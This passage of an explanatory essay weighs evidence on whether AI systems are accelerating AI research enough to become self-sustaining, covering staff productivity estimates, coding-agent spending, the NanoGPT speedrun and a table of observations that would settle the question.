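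Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

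The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is the staff's own estimate. Technical workers in a separate survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% a point. People's work is also only one input to research. If it counts for a third and computing for the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, making people four times as productive raises research output by only 59%, or 3% a point.

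The 9% could also understate the current rate, because it is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the last eight multiplied that by 3.1, the recent rate would already be 15%. The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It would fall to about 7% using the estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year, and rise to about 18% using 2.5-fold. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore weak evidence that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. In a note for METR (2026) about an earlier version, two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

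AI companies are using much more AI in their research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This spending shows that OpenAI expects a benefit, but it does not measure that benefit.

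Models also appear to be improving at research judgement, the skill for which data are supposed to be scarcest. In a comparison by Anthropic, a model from April 2026 made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is some evidence against the view that such judgement cannot be learned without new kinds of data, although Anthropic was testing its own models.

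AI systems have had less impressive results on a narrower problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, or about 4% each. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for every 1% gained, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already refined, and they made only small contributions. Experiments in the speedrun are cheap and the results are easy to check, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain why the models contributed so little.

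The easy improvements may have run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. On this view, an agent can make a burst of progress when it first works on a problem but little afterwards, until a better agent can make the harder improvements.

Progress could also stall because AI improves only part of the process. If two parts of training each use half of the computation and AI can improve only one, it can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may first accelerate in narrow fields such as algorithms, software and mathematics, while broader abilities improve more slowly. Reed would then be partly right, although a narrow system might still discover the efficient learning algorithm that Davidson expects.

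### What to look for

Rapid progress alone would not settle the dispute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, AI progress amplifies itself if the feedback from each improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next. Progress can be fast without amplifying itself, for example because companies are buying more computers. It can also start amplifying itself before anyone notices an acceleration.

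More informative observations would test particular steps of the argument:

| Observation | Favours a tight limit | Favours continued acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples needed to teach a new skill | About as many for each new model | Fewer for each new model |
| Use of techniques invented after a model's training data end | Much worse than with older techniques | Nearly as good after reading a short description |
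| Learning methods developed on code and mathematics | Lose their efficiency on unfamiliar work | Keep it, including on physical and slow tasks |
| Ten times the AI research labour with the same computing | Progress less than twice as fast | Progress more than three times as fast |
| Small training experiments | Often mislead about large models | Predict large models reliably |
| Research gain for each point of capability | Stays well below the threshold | Rises past it |

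Outsiders can make some of these observations, such as how well a model uses a technique newer than its training data. Others depend on records that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI systems.
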